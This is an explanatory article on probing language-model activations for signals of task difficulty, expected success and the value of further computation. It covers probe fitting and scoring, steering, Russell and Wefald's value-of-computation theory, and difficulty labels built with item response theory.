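# Do language models represent task difficulty, expected correctness and the value of further computation?

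## Activations, linear probes and how their predictions are scored

A large language model is a neural network that produces text one piece at a time, and at every step it computes long lists of numbers that never appear in its output. Researchers can fit a simple classifier, called a probe, to these numbers. Before the model has written a word in response to a question, a probe can predict better than chance how hard people find the question, whether the model will answer it correctly and how long the model will reason about it. It is much less clear what information the probe is using. The numbers might contain an estimate of how much further thinking would improve the answer, weighed against the computation it would take, which is roughly what theorists mean by the value of computation, or they might contain something simpler that tends to correlate with this value, such as the topic of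 the question.

Fitting a probe requires access to a model's internals, so nearly all the public evidence comes from open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. The models studied have up to about 70 billion parameters, and the test questions are mostly about mathematics, code and facts. Larger commercial systems may behave differently.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and converts each token into a vector, a list of numbers. A transformer, the design behind most current language models, passes these vectors through a stack of layers, typically a few dozen. At each layer and token position, the model has one vector, called the activation, which usually has thousands of entries.

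Layers add to the activation and do not replace it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of research on model internals, write the update, leaving out some rescaling, in this form:

hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

Here hₗ is the activation after layer l, and aₗ is the output of attention, which moves information between token positions. fₗ is the output of a small feed-forward network that works on each position separately. The activation at any depth is therefore the original token vector plus the attention and feed-forward outputs of all the layers so far. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream.

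Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at the first word of a question contains no information about the rest of it. A single activation can reflect the whole question only at the question's last token or later. Chat software adds a fixed template after the question. For the Qwen models, a family of open-weight models from Alibaba, the template consists of a marker that closes the user's message, a line break, a marker that opens a new turn, the word "assistant" and another line break. Since these tokens are the same for every question, any difference between two activations at the same template position must come from the earlier text. The model computes the first token of its answer from the last template position, so researchers usually take the pre-generation activation there, after the model has read the question and before it writes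 anything.

The final token is not always the best position for a probe. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) tried every template position in *LLMs Encode Their Failures*. For one Qwen mathematics model, the best position on three of four datasets was four tokens before the end, which in that template is the marker that closes the user's message.

In a reasoning model, which is trained to write a long chain of thought before it answers, the same position is further from the outcome, so a probe there must predict the result of a long text the model has not yet written. The template of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, ends with a marker that opens the thinking, so the whole chain of thought comes after it. Lugoloobi and colleagues allowed GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight reasoning model from OpenAI, up to 131,072 tokens per problem, compared with 3,000 for the Qwen mathematics models.

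### Fitting a probe

To get labels for a probe, the experimenter runs the model on questions with known answers and grades its responses. If the model samples its answers at random, it can get a question right on one attempt and wrong on the next, so the natural label is the expected success rate, which is the probability that this model answers this question correctly under these sampling settings. The experimenter estimates this rate as the share of correct answers among K attempts. Lugoloobi and colleagues used 50 attempts for the Qwen mathematics models and 5 for GPT-OSS-20B, which takes more compute to run. For a question that a model gets right half the time, the standard error of the label is about 0.07 with 50 attempts and 0.22 with 5, and noise of that size limits how well any probe can score. The alternative is a yes-or-no label, such as whether the most common of five answers is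 correct.

Without changing the model, the experimenter then stores each question's activation at every candidate layer and position, and fits a weighted sum of the activation's entries to the labels. There are three common ways to find these weights.

Ridge regression suits continuous labels such as success rates. It chooses weights w and a constant b to minimise

Σ (y − w·h − b)² + λ‖w‖²

where y is the label, h the activation, and the sum runs over the training questions. The last term penalises large weights, and λ sets how strongly.

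Logistic regression suits yes-or-no labels. It passes the weighted sum through the function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and treats the result p = σ(w·h + b) as the probability of success. The weights minimise

−Σ [y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p)] + λ‖w‖²

so a confident wrong forecast costs a lot.

The difference of class means needs no optimisation at all. Moreno Cencerrado, Gonzalvez Hawthorne and colleagues (2025), in *No Answer Needed*, average the activations of the questions that the model answered correctly (m₁) and of those that it got wrong (m₀), and take w = m₁ − m₀. The score of a new question is its position along this line, measured from the midpoint m of the two averages:

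score(h) = (h − m)·w / ‖w‖

Suppose activations had only two entries. The model answers two training questions correctly, with activations (3, 5) and (5, 5), and fails on two others, with activations (0, 2) and (2, 0). The class means are (4, 5) and (1, 1). Their difference is w = (3, 4), which has length 5, and their midpoint is (2.5, 3). A new question with activation (3, 4) scores (0.5 × 3 + 1 × 4)/5 = 1.1, so the probe predicts success. Another with activation (2, 1) scores −1.9, so the probe predicts failure.

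Ridge regression on the same four points, with labels 1 and 0 and λ = 2, predicts a success rate of 0.10h₁ + 0.15h₂ − 0.20, where h₁ and h₂ are the two entries. For the new questions, this gives 0.70 and 0.15. The weights point in a slightly different direction from (3, 4) because regression accounts for the correlation between the two entries. As λ grows, the ridge direction moves towards the difference of means. The formula predicts 1.05 for the training question at (5, 5), but a success rate cannot exceed 1, which is one reason to prefer logistic regression when the label is yes or no.

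The main danger in training a probe is overfitting, which the example with four points in two dimensions doesn't show. One of the datasets that Lugoloobi and colleagues used, problems from an American school mathematics competition, has 640 training questions, far fewer than the number of entries in a typical activation. With so many weights, some weighted sum will fit almost any labelling of the training questions perfectly, even a random one. The penalty limits overfitting, but detecting it requires testing the probe on questions that weren't used in training.

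The layer and position should be chosen using questions that are used neither to fit the probes nor to test them. With 28 layers, five template positions and eight values of λ, there are 1,120 candidate probes. Lugoloobi and colleagues set aside a fifth of the training questions for validation, picked the probe that scored best on them, and ran only that probe on the test questions, once. With so many candidates, the best validation score is partly luck. On problems from the AIME, a harder competition, the probe chosen for GPT-OSS-20B at its highest reasoning setting had an AUROC (explained below) of 0.761 in validation and 0.286 in the test, where 0.5 is guessing. The test set held 30 problems, and the model fails very few of them at that setting, so the test score depends on where one or two failures happened to rank and is little evidence that the probe is either good or bad.

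### Ranking and calibration

The usual score for continuous labels is the Spearman correlation, which measures the agreement between two rankings on a scale from −1 to 1. For example, if four questions have true success rates of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.1, and a probe predicts 0.55, 0.60, 0.40 and 0.30, the probe swaps the top two and orders the rest correctly. When there are no ties, the correlation is 1 − 6Σd²/(n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of questions and d is the difference between each question's true and predicted ranks. Here it is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. The predictions are far too close together, but this doesn't affect the score because it depends only on rank.

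For yes-or-no labels, the usual metric is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen success scores higher than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as one half (*Confidence Is Not a Promise*, 2026). An AUROC of 1 means that every success scores higher than every failure. If three successes score 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4 and two failures score 0.6 and 0.2, the success scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83.

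A probe's AUROC depends on the set of questions it is tested on. If the set mixes primary-school sums with olympiad problems, almost any measure of difficulty will separate successes from failures, but the same probe may do little better than guessing on the olympiad problems alone. Two probes with similar AUROCs also don't necessarily agree on individual cases. *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations* (2026) compared probes that distinguish rhetorical questions from questions that seek information. Logistic regression was only slightly better than the difference of means, yet the Spearman correlation between their rankings was just 0.6 to 0.8.

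Neither score measures whether the predicted probabilities are right. A probe is calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the questions to which it gives 70% succeed. Suppose a probe gives 98% to 50 questions, of which 45 succeed, and 96% to another 50, of which 10 succeed. Its AUROC is 0.85, which would count as a good result, but its probabilities are far too high. It forecasts 97 successes in 100, and there are only 55. Its Brier score, the average squared gap between forecast and outcome, is 0.42, whereas a forecast of 55% for every question would get 0.25. That constant forecast is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5 because it doesn't rank the questions.

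Platt scaling corrects the first probe's probabilities. It takes the probe's raw score z, before it is converted to a probability, and fits two numbers a and b on held-out data so that σ(az + b) matches the observed outcomes, as *Measuring Calibration in Deep Learning* (2019) describes. In the example, the raw scores are 3.89 and 3.18, and a ≈ 5.0 and b ≈ −17.3 turn them into 90% and 20%. The Brier score falls to 0.125, but the AUROC stays at 0.85 because a is positive, so the scaling doesn't change the order of the questions.

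Calibration matters when someone acts on the predicted probabilities. A rule that sends a question to a stronger model when the predicted chance of success is below one half would send none of the 100 questions using the uncalibrated probe, and 50 after scaling. But the scaling is reliable only for questions like those used to fit a and b. On a harder set, the probe may still rank the questions well while its probabilities are wrong again. Many studies report only AUROC, which is reasonable for comparing signals on different scales but does not show whether any of them could be used to estimate a probability, let alone a value.

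### Decodable does not mean used

A good score on unseen questions shows that the label is decodable: a weighted sum of the activation's entries predicts it. The score does not show that the model uses this information. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) attributes this limitation to the probing procedure, in which the experimenter trains the probe separately from the model and the probe's score does not depend on what the later layers do with the activation. Activations can also carry information that the model does not need for its task. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) trained small networks on artificial data in which one property was noise with respect to the task, and probes still recovered that property well above chance.

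There is some reason to take linear probes more seriously than elaborate ones. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (Saurez, Lee and Har, 2026) points out that parts of a transformer, including its output layer, take weighted sums of the residual stream, and argues that whatever the model reads in this way must lie along fixed directions. A linear probe therefore finds information in a form the model could read, though the model may not read it. A failed linear probe is weak evidence that the information is absent. In one of the paper's experiments, a small transformer with a nonlinear output stage reached about 95% accuracy on a division task, while a linear probe on the same activations reached about 20%.

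Text-only baselines test whether the wording of the question already gives the label away. They are trained on the same labels as the probe but have no access to the activations. The simplest baseline counts words. A stronger one, TF-IDF, weights each word by how often it occurs in the question and how rare it is elsewhere. The hardest to beat is a classifier fitted to an embedding, a vector from an outside model that summarises the text. *Excess Separability* (2026), which uses probes to detect whether a model has seen test questions in training, requires comparison with the strongest possible classifier based on surface text. That is the right standard here too, because beating a word count proves little.

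Control tasks measure how much of a probe's score could come from memorisation. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) gave every word in the vocabulary a random label and trained probes to predict it from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They defined selectivity as a probe's accuracy on a real task, identifying parts of speech, minus its accuracy on this random one. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the random one, a selectivity of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. Although the two probes were almost equally accurate on the real task, the network could have achieved most of its accuracy by memorising words.

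This control does not transfer directly to whole questions, and Belinkov notes the same problem for sentence-level properties in general. Most questions, unlike words, do not recur in the test data, so there is little for a probe to memorise. It is more likely to rely on an easily detected feature that correlates with success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shows how to adapt the control. Its probes could have scored well by detecting an activation's position in the text, since success rates differed between positions. The control therefore shuffled the labels among activations at the same position, which preserved each position's success rate but removed any other relationship between activations and labels. The probes trained on the real labels still outperformed the control, by an average of 0.28 AUROC for one model and 0.26 for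 the other. A similar control for difficulty could shuffle labels among questions of the same topic or length.

Testing a probe on new datasets can reveal shortcuts that researchers didn't think to control for. If the geometry problems in one dataset are the hard ones, a probe can succeed by detecting geometry, but it will fail on a dataset where geometry problems are easy. Moreno Cencerrado and colleagues compared their probe with a classifier that used embeddings from outside the model. The classifier usually did better than the probe on the trivia questions that both had trained on, but usually did worse on other factual questions. Success on a new dataset is evidence that a probe detects something more general than the quirks of one dataset, though two datasets can share a quirk.

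Steering tests whether a direction affects the model's behaviour, which the checks above do not. The experimenter adds the direction to the activations, or subtracts it, while the model runs, and observes how the output changes. The direction is often the probe's own weight vector or a difference of class means. In the two-dimensional example, adding twice the unit vector (0.6, 0.8) to the activation (2, 1) moves it to (3.2, 2.6) and raises its score from −1.9 to 0.1. The score must rise by arithmetic, so the evidence is whether the model then answers differently or reasons for longer. The experimenter can also remove the direction by subtracting the activation's component along it, which turns (2, 1) into (0.8, −0.6), whose weighted sum along (3, 4) is zero.

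Barez and colleagues take a consistent change in behaviour under steering as evidence that the direction has a causal influence, but warn against treating it as an explanation of the mechanism. The added vector may disturb several things at once or act through a pathway the model does not normally use, and a direction that works for one model or task may fail on another. A null result is also ambiguous, because the model may encode the same information elsewhere in its activations.

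## What the value of a computation is, and why it is not difficulty

A probe learns to predict whatever label the experimenter gives it, and it is harder to label how much further thinking would help than whether an answer was correct. The standard definition of a computation's value comes from the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Eric Wefald, who proposed in 1991 that an agent should choose its computations as it chooses its actions, by what it expects to gain from them.

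An agent that acts now takes the action that looks best on its present beliefs. If it computes first, its beliefs change and a different action may come to look better. The value of a computation is the expected improvement from this possible change of mind, minus the cost of computing. With a small change of notation, De Sabbata, Sumers and colleagues (2024), in *Rational Metareasoning for Large Language Models*, write it as:

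VOC(c, s) = E[ maxₐ E[U(a) | s′] ] − maxₐ E[U(a) | s] − cost(c)

Here s is the agent's current belief state, s′ is its belief state after computation c, and U(a) is the utility of action a. The outer expectation averages over the possible results of c, which the agent cannot know in advance.

When a language model answers a question, the actions are the possible answers and a computation is another stretch of reasoning or another attempt. If a correct answer is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, the first two terms are the probabilities of being right after the computation and before it. Suppose a model has a 0.6 probability of being right if it answers now and 0.7 if it first generates another thousand tokens. If those tokens cost as much as 0.04 of a correct answer, the value of the computation is 0.7 − 0.6 − 0.04 = 0.06. The cost may be the price of the hardware, the user's waiting time or the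 lost chance to use the tokens on other questions. *Rational Metareasoning, Chapter 3* (Liu, 1999), a summary of Russell and Wefald's theory, explains that subtracting a single number for the cost assumes that a delay costs the same whichever action follows. This assumption is mild for question answering.

A computation has value only if it can change what the agent does, which is the starting point of *Computing the Value of Computation for Planning* (Sezener, 2018). Resolving a large uncertainty can therefore be worthless. *Selecting Computations* (Hay, Russell and colleagues, 2012) gives an example with two options. The first has a utility of 1.5 or −1.5 and the second has a utility of 1.75 or 0.25, with both outcomes equally likely in each case. The agent prefers the second, which averages 1. Finding out the first option's utility is worth 0.25, before subtracting anything for the computation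 itself, because half the time the agent would switch and gain 0.5. Finding out the second's utility is worth nothing by itself, since even 0.25 beats the first option's average of zero. Adding a third option with a known utility of 1 leaves the agent just as uncertain about the first two. But finding out about the second is now worth 0.375, more than finding out about the first, because the agent can switch to the third option if the second turns out to be 0.25.

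### One-step and full values

The formula above assumes that the agent acts as soon as the computation ends. It therefore gives the one-step, or myopic, value, which can be too low when a single computation cannot change the agent's choice but several could.

In another example from Hay and colleagues, option A succeeds half the time. Option B's success rate is either one third or two thirds, with equal probability, and the agent can simulate B before choosing. After one simulated success, B's estimated success rate is 5/9, and after one simulated failure it is 4/9. The agent would choose B in the first case and A in the second, so its expected success rate rises from 0.5 to 0.528. One simulation is worth running if this gain of 0.028 exceeds the penalty for running it.

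Suppose each simulation subtracts 0.005 from the agent's utility, and the first one fails. A second simulation cannot improve the choice, because a success would only bring B back to 1/2, level with A. Its one-step value is −0.005, so a myopic agent stops. But two successes in a row, which have probability 2/9, would raise B to 5/9. If the agent simulates once more, and then again only if that simulation succeeds, the expected value of its choice rises by 0.0123 and the simulations subtract 0.0072 on average, so it should continue.

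The full value gives a computation credit for the later computations it makes worthwhile. Hay and colleagues define it through a metalevel decision process, in which the states are the results of the computations so far. In each state the agent either runs another computation and pays for it, or stops and takes the best action. If the agent continues optimally, the value of being in state s is

V(s) = max{ maxₐ E[U(a) | s], max꜀ ( E[V(s′)] − cost(c) ) }

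where the first entry is the value of stopping and the second is the value of computing at least once more. The full value of computation c is then E[V(s′)] − cost(c), minus the value of stopping now.

Hay and colleagues prove that wherever the myopic policy would compute, the optimal policy computes too. Further computation is therefore worthwhile whenever its one-step value is positive, and may still be worthwhile when that value is negative. Callaway, Gul and colleagues (2017) point out in *Learning to select computations* that the two policies agree when each computation improves the decision less than the one before. Mathematical reasoning can easily violate this condition, because most lines of a derivation may leave the chance of a correct answer unchanged until the last few lines determine whether the answer is correct. The gain per token in such a derivation is close to zero almost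 everywhere, so anyone labelling activations with the gain has to measure it over a long enough stretch of computation.

Hay and colleagues also prove that an optimal agent's expected number of computations is at most the value of perfect information divided by the cost of one computation. In the example with options A and B, learning B's success rate for certain would be worth 0.083, so at a cost of 0.005 per simulation, the agent runs at most about 17 simulations on average.

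The exact full value of a computation is rarely practical to calculate. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (Russell and Subramanian, 1995) observes that choosing computations is often harder than solving the original problem. *Metareasoning for Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lin, 2015) explains why for planning programs. Finding out what a planner would achieve with more time may require running it to the end, which leaves nothing to decide. The calculation also takes time, so the agent would have to decide how long to spend on it, then how long to spend on that decision, and so on without end. The same problem arises with language models. The sure way to find out whether a thousand more tokens would correct an answer is to generate them, and by then all the computation has been done.

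Practical agents therefore use approximations, and crude ones can work well. *On Optimal Game-Tree Search Using Rational Meta-Reasoning* (Russell and Wefald, 1989) showed that the one-step assumption does not hold in general. The paper's Othello program relied on this assumption and still clearly beat a standard search program, while examining far fewer positions.

Callaway and colleagues went further and had a program learn the approximation. In one test problem, which was small enough to solve exactly, an agent predicts a yes-or-no outcome after gathering up to 29 pieces of noisy evidence, each of which carries a penalty. A weighted sum of three features (the one-step gain, the gain from perfect information and the penalty) accounted for between 90.8% and 100% of the variance in the exact value, depending on the size of the penalty. The policy learned from these features came within 5.2%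 of optimal performance and on average did 20% better than the myopic policy. A linear probe also computes a weighted sum, so a language model could in principle hold a good value estimate in a form that a probe could read. But Callaway and colleagues calculated their features from a correct model of the problem, and a language model would first have to learn something equivalent.

### Repeated sampling with a checker

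One case is simple enough to work out in full. A model attempts a question several times, each attempt is correct with probability p independently of the others, and a checker, such as a set of unit tests for code, recognises a correct answer. With b attempts, the chance of at least one correct answer is 1 − (1 − p)ᵇ. Attempt b makes a difference only if the first b − 1 attempts fail and it succeeds, so its marginal gain is

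p(1 − p)ᵇ⁻¹

Damani, Shenfeld and colleagues (2024) trained a small network to predict such gains from a model's activations. Their paper, *Learning How Hard to Think*, prints the exponent as b, but it defines the marginal reward as the expected reward with b samples minus the expected reward with b − 1, which gives an exponent of b − 1.

For b of 2 or more, the derivative of the gain with respect to p is (1 − p)ᵇ⁻²(1 − bp), so the gain peaks at p = 1/b and falls towards zero on either side. The second attempt therefore adds most on questions that the model gets right half the time, and the tenth on questions that it gets right one time in ten.

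Suppose that each attempt costs 0.05 of a correct answer, and that someone must fix the number of attempts in advance.

| Success probability p | Gain from attempt 1 | Attempt 2 | Attempt 3 | Attempt 6 | Attempt 7 | Attempts worth their cost | Net value of attempts after the first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.900 | 0.090 | 0.009 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 2 | 0.04 |
| 0.3 | 0.300 | 0.210 | 0.147 | 0.050 | 0.035 | 6 | 0.33 |
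| 0.02 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.019 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0 | 0 |

The easy question is worth two attempts, the medium one six (the sixth adds 0.0504, just above its cost) and the hardest none. Further computation has little value on the easy question because the model has probably solved it already, and none on the hardest because an attempt is too unlikely to succeed. A rule that gave more attempts to harder questions would give the most to the hardest, where every attempt loses money on average.

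If the checker runs after every attempt, sampling can stop at the first success, and the values change. The next attempt succeeds with probability p however many have already failed. An agent that knows p should therefore keep trying until it succeeds if p is above 0.05, and never start if p is below that. Above 0.05, the expected number of attempts is 1/p, which rises from 1.1 at p = 0.9 to 16.7 at p = 0.06, but at p = 0.04 the agent makes no attempts.

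Measured gains from more computation are also not proportional to difficulty. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) compared a single chain of thought with methods that used 15 to 20 times as much computation. Accuracy rose by 2.2 percentage points on easy tasks (from 94.4%), 8.5 points on medium tasks (from 53.0%) and 9.0 points on hard tasks (from 8.4%). The gains on medium and hard tasks were nearly equal, although their starting accuracies were about 45 points apart. Each gain is an average over many tasks, so the 9-point gain on hard tasks could come from a few tasks that gained a lot and many that gained nothing.

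### The same question under different procedures

When a question has no checker, a common procedure is to sample several answers and take the most frequent one. With two possible answers and three samples, the majority is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p), where p is the success rate per sample. Voting raises accuracy from 0.6 to 0.648 but lowers it from 0.4 to 0.352, because it amplifies whichever answer the model gives more often. With a perfect checker, the same three samples would raise 0.6 to 0.936 and 0.4 to 0.784. For the question with p = 0.4, two extra samples therefore add 0.384 to accuracy with a perfect checker and subtract 0.048 with voting, although the question's difficulty and success rate per sample are the same in both cases.

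Under Russell and Wefald's definition, the benefit of a computation, before accounting for the time and compute it uses, cannot be negative, because an agent with coherent beliefs can always keep its original choice. If such an agent knew that its majority answer was probably wrong, it would give the other one. A fixed voting rule always returns the majority answer, so more samples can make the result worse. A longer chain of thought can also do this by replacing a correct answer with a wrong one. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) measured the gain from successive increases in the reasoning budget and found that it turned negative sooner on easy problems than on hard ones. One likely reason is that the first answer to an easy problem is usually right, so a later change is usually for the worse.

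### Equal success rates, unequal gains

In the checker example, the success rate determines the gain only because the attempts are independent and identical. Longer reasoning is different, since each step builds on earlier ones. Suppose a model is right 20% of the time when it immediately answers either of two questions, one asking for the birth year of an obscure painter and the other for the product of two six-digit numbers. Working through the multiplication step by step may make the model almost certain to get the product right, but writing more is unlikely to produce the birth year if the model doesn't remember it.

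There is broad evidence for this contrast. De Sabbata and colleagues found that explicit reasoning helps mainly on mathematics and logic, as did an earlier analysis of more than 100 papers. *GIM* (2026), a benchmark that estimates a separate ability score for each model at each thinking level, compared the gains by type of task. Going from medium to high thinking raised the score by 0.26 on logical reasoning and by 0.12 to 0.13 on world knowledge and on spatial and intuitive tasks. But going from low to medium raised the score on spatial and intuitive tasks by 0.42, the largest gain of any category. So the gain depends on how much thinking the model has already done as well as on the type of question. These categories were not matched for success rate, so this is weaker evidence than measurements of the painter and multiplication examples would be.

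Hasan, Jain and Samin (2026), in *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?*, give an account of how questions with equal success rates can come apart. They divide solving a problem into discovering a workable strategy and executing it. Let α be the probability of discovering a strategy in any one block of computation, and ε(m) the probability of completing the proof within m blocks once the model has a strategy, counting the block of discovery. The chance of success within K blocks is

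s(K) = Σ α(1 − α)ᵏ⁻¹ ε(K − k + 1), summed over k from 1 to K

With one block, this is αε(1). Suppose on one problem α = 0.1 and execution always succeeds at once, while on another α = 0.2 but execution succeeds at once only half the time and otherwise needs a second block. With one block, the model solves each problem 10% of the time. With eight blocks, it solves the first 57% of the time and the second 81% of the time.

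They tested this account on 57 olympiad-style problems, with blocks of 200,000 tokens. To measure execution separately, they gave the models a verified solution sketch of at most 25 words. Then they predicted how many of 171 unaided attempts would succeed as each attempt grew to eight blocks. For Claude Opus 4.8, predictions from the short-run success rate alone had a typical error of 7.16 solved attempts, and adding measured execution reduced the error to 2.87. For GPT-5.5, which nearly always completed a proof within one block given the sketch, the success rate alone did slightly better, with an error of 2.40 against 3.66. The success rate can therefore be nearly sufficient for one model and inadequate for another. These errors are for totals over all the problems, so they don't show how well either method predicts the gain on a particular problem.

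### Five quantities

"Difficulty" can refer to several things that a probe might detect, and each depends on different facts.

| Quantity | What it depends on |
|---|---|
| Human-rated difficulty | the question, and the people who attempt or rate it |
| Expected success rate | the question, the model and the sampling settings |
| Expected reasoning length | the question, the model's habits from training, and any limit on tokens |
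| Marginal gain | the question, the model, the procedure and the computation already done |
| Value net of cost | everything that affects marginal gain, plus the price of computation and what a correct answer is worth |

Human-rated difficulty can replace the success rate if the model tends to fail on the same problems as people. Models also tend to write longer reasoning on problems they get right less often. *The Art of Scaling Test-Time Compute for Large Language Models* (2025) found this pattern on every dataset when it averaged success rate and reasoning length over models and samples. Any of these measures may be good enough for sorting a mixed set of questions into rough levels of difficulty.

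The length of a model's reasoning does not show how much of it was useful. *Thinking Past the Answer* (2026) defines a problem's difficulty for a given model as the least computation after which the model can give the correct answer. Text beyond that point makes the reasoning longer but does not change the difficulty. Two problems with equally long chains of thought can therefore differ greatly in difficulty by this definition. For both, the gain from continuing past a correct answer is zero or negative.

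*Humans Disengage, Reasoning Models Persist* (Wang, 2026) compared the effort that people and reasoning models spent on visual puzzles. Models wrote somewhat longer chains of thought on puzzles that took people longer, with Spearman correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. But within the same puzzle, people's successful attempts lasted about 27% longer than their failed ones, while models' successful chains of thought were about 21% shorter than their failed ones. People and models can therefore spend more effort on similar puzzles and still differ greatly in how long they persist when they fail. The data contain only one attempt per model on each puzzle, so the result for models comes from comparing different models and provides little evidence about when any one model stops. A long failed attempt also doesn't prove that continuing was a mistake, because the value of continuing depends on the prospects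 at the time, not the outcome.

If attempts are independent and a checker picks out the correct ones, the success rate exactly determines the marginal gain, which rises and then falls as the success rate increases. When computation costs the same and a correct answer is worth the same for every question, marginal gain ranks questions in the same order as value, so a fixed threshold on the gain is enough to decide when to stop. Reasoning length would be a good guide to value only if the model already used its tokens well, and whether models do this is part of what needs testing.

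### Tests for a value estimate

These quantities overlap so much that almost any signal of difficulty will correlate with value on some set of questions. There is better reason to call a signal an estimate of value if it varies with the gain among questions that have the same success rate. For example, a probe for value, unlike a probe for difficulty, should give the painter and the multiplication different scores. Testing this requires measured gains as labels. Wang proposes a suitable experiment, which randomly assigns runs of one model on one question to different token budgets, samples repeatedly, and asks for an answer in the same way whenever the reasoning ends or the budget runs out. The difference in success rate between two budgets is then the average gain from the extra tokens.

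An estimate of value should also change with the budget, the procedure and the cost, even when the question stays the same. In Sezener's example, a chess player short of time may ignore a complicated move because they can't think it through. Sezener defines an action's value in two ways, one for an agent that can compute no further and one for an agent that can compute without limit, and the value of a computation depends on which definition is used.

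*Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (Fan, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) gave seven reasoning models exams of 5, 10 or 20 mathematics questions, with visible point values and one token budget for the whole exam. The models hardly used the point values in dividing their effort. When points were set at random, the correlation between a question's points and the tokens spent on it was 0.00, 0.04 and 0.11 for the three exam lengths. Position mattered far more, with later questions receiving fewer tokens. In exams with equal points, the correlations between position and tokens were −0.17, −0.38 and −0.48. The models might still represent the value of further work and fail to act on it. Training can also change this behaviour. *ROI-Reasoning* (Zhao, Tian and colleagues, 2026) improved scores under a shared budget by training models to predict how much computation each problem would need and to skip problems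 that were not worth attempting.

A signal that does not change with the cost of further computation could still estimate the gain, if a later step compares the two. *DeepJEPA* (2026), a system that predicts how an environment will change, works this way. One component predicts how much another internal update would reduce the error, and the system keeps updating, up to a maximum of four updates, while that prediction exceeds a fixed threshold. A probe on that component would not detect the cost, even though the system as a whole weighs it against the gain.

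An estimate of the value of further computation should also change as the model reasons. Solving a question doesn't make it less difficult, but it reduces the value of further work on it to zero. Failed attempts should lower the estimate too. Suppose an agent initially considers every success rate from 0 to 1 on a question equally likely. After n failures and no successes, its estimated chance of success on the next attempt is 1/(n + 2). If each attempt uses compute worth 5% of the value of a success, the agent should stop after 18 failures, when the expected gain has fallen to the value of the compute. Activations from before generation can contain at most the starting estimate, so evidence of updating has to come from activations during the reasoning.

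Finally, changing the signal should shift computation to the questions where it improves the answer. If steering along a direction makes the model write more on every question, the direction controls length. If the direction carried an estimate of value, then raising it on the multiplication question, for instance, should make the model keep working, and lowering it on the question about the painter should make the model stop. The results should also be better for the same total number of tokens.

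These tests may demand too much. Every practical estimate of value is an approximation, and one that takes little compute might ignore anything that rarely varied during training. If a model always trained with the same procedure and the same price per token, representing either would not have helped it, and its estimate would not respond when an experimenter changed them. The estimate could still have served as a value estimate under the conditions in which the model learned it. Human thinking may rely on similar signals. *Monitor-Generate-Verify (MGV)* (Oh and Gobet, 2025) describes a model of memory in which the feeling of knowing something, without yet recalling it, helps determine how long to keep searching. That feeling resembles an estimate of the chance of success, but its function is to guide the decision about whether further search is worthwhile.

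The objection is a reason to relax some of the tests, but not all of them. Otherwise every predictor of difficulty would count as an estimate of value. At the least, the signal must predict the gain from further computation better than the success rate does. Since the gain can peak at intermediate success rates, the comparison should allow any smooth curve from success rate to gain, not just a straight line. It should also use questions that can have the same success rate but different gains. In repeated sampling with a perfect checker, the success rate already determines the gain, so no signal can do better. Beating the success rate would still not show that the model computes anything like a value, because the wording alone is enough to tell a question about a painter from a multiplication problem. A text-only baseline trained on the same gains is therefore as necessary here as it is for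 difficulty.

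## Problem difficulty as people rate it

Human-rated difficulty is the only one of the five quantities that doesn't depend on the model, and linear probes predict it better than the other four. The significance of this result depends on where the labels come from. Even labels based on people's results largely reflect which competition a problem was written for, and one dataset that researchers have described as human-annotated contains ratings from a language model.

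### From solve rates to difficulty labels

The share of people who solve a problem is a poor measure of its difficulty when different people attempt different problems. A problem that half of all olympiad contestants solve is much harder than one that half of a primary-school class solves. Item response theory, a family of statistical models from educational testing, deals with this by estimating people's abilities and problems' difficulties on the same scale. In its simplest form, the probability that a person with ability θ solves a problem with difficulty b is

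P(correct) = 1/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

The chance that a person solves a problem depends only on the difference between the person's ability and the problem's difficulty. A person whose ability equals the difficulty solves the problem half the time, and one whose ability is one unit higher solves it 73% of the time.

Suppose the entrants to a junior contest all have ability 0 and the entrants to a senior contest all have ability 2. If half of the juniors solve problem A, its difficulty is 0. If 73% of the seniors solve problem B, its difficulty is 1. Problem B is harder, although a larger share of entrants solved it. This conclusion depends on the assumed two-unit gap in ability between the groups. If nobody enters both contests, the solve rates alone can't determine that gap, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty in one contest leaves all the predicted solve rates unchanged.

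Ding, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Easy2Hard-Bench*, used this method to label 3,975 problems from American mathematics competitions. The problems come from the AMC contests for middle and high schools, the harder AIME, and the Harvard-MIT Mathematics Tournament, whose hardest problems are at olympiad level. The organisers publish how many entrants solved each problem, or scores from which this can be calculated. Since the AMC is multiple choice, the model includes a probability c of guessing correctly:

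P(correct) = c + (1 − c)/(1 + e^−(θ − b))

With five options and c = 0.2, an entrant whose ability matches the problem's difficulty answers correctly 60% of the time. After fitting the model, Ding and colleagues rescaled the difficulties to run from 0 to 1. On this scale, a question about two people frosting cupcakes at different speeds is rated 0.13, while a question about how many distinct integers a 16 × 16 table can contain, if no row or column has more than four distinct integers, is rated 0.78.

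To compare problems from different contests, Ding and colleagues assumed that the entrants at each contest level are equally able from year to year. They used contest difficulty ratings from Art of Problem Solving, an online community for competition mathematics, as a reference. The resulting labels combine a problem's solve rate with the level of its contest, so a probe that detected only the contest would rank many of the problems correctly.

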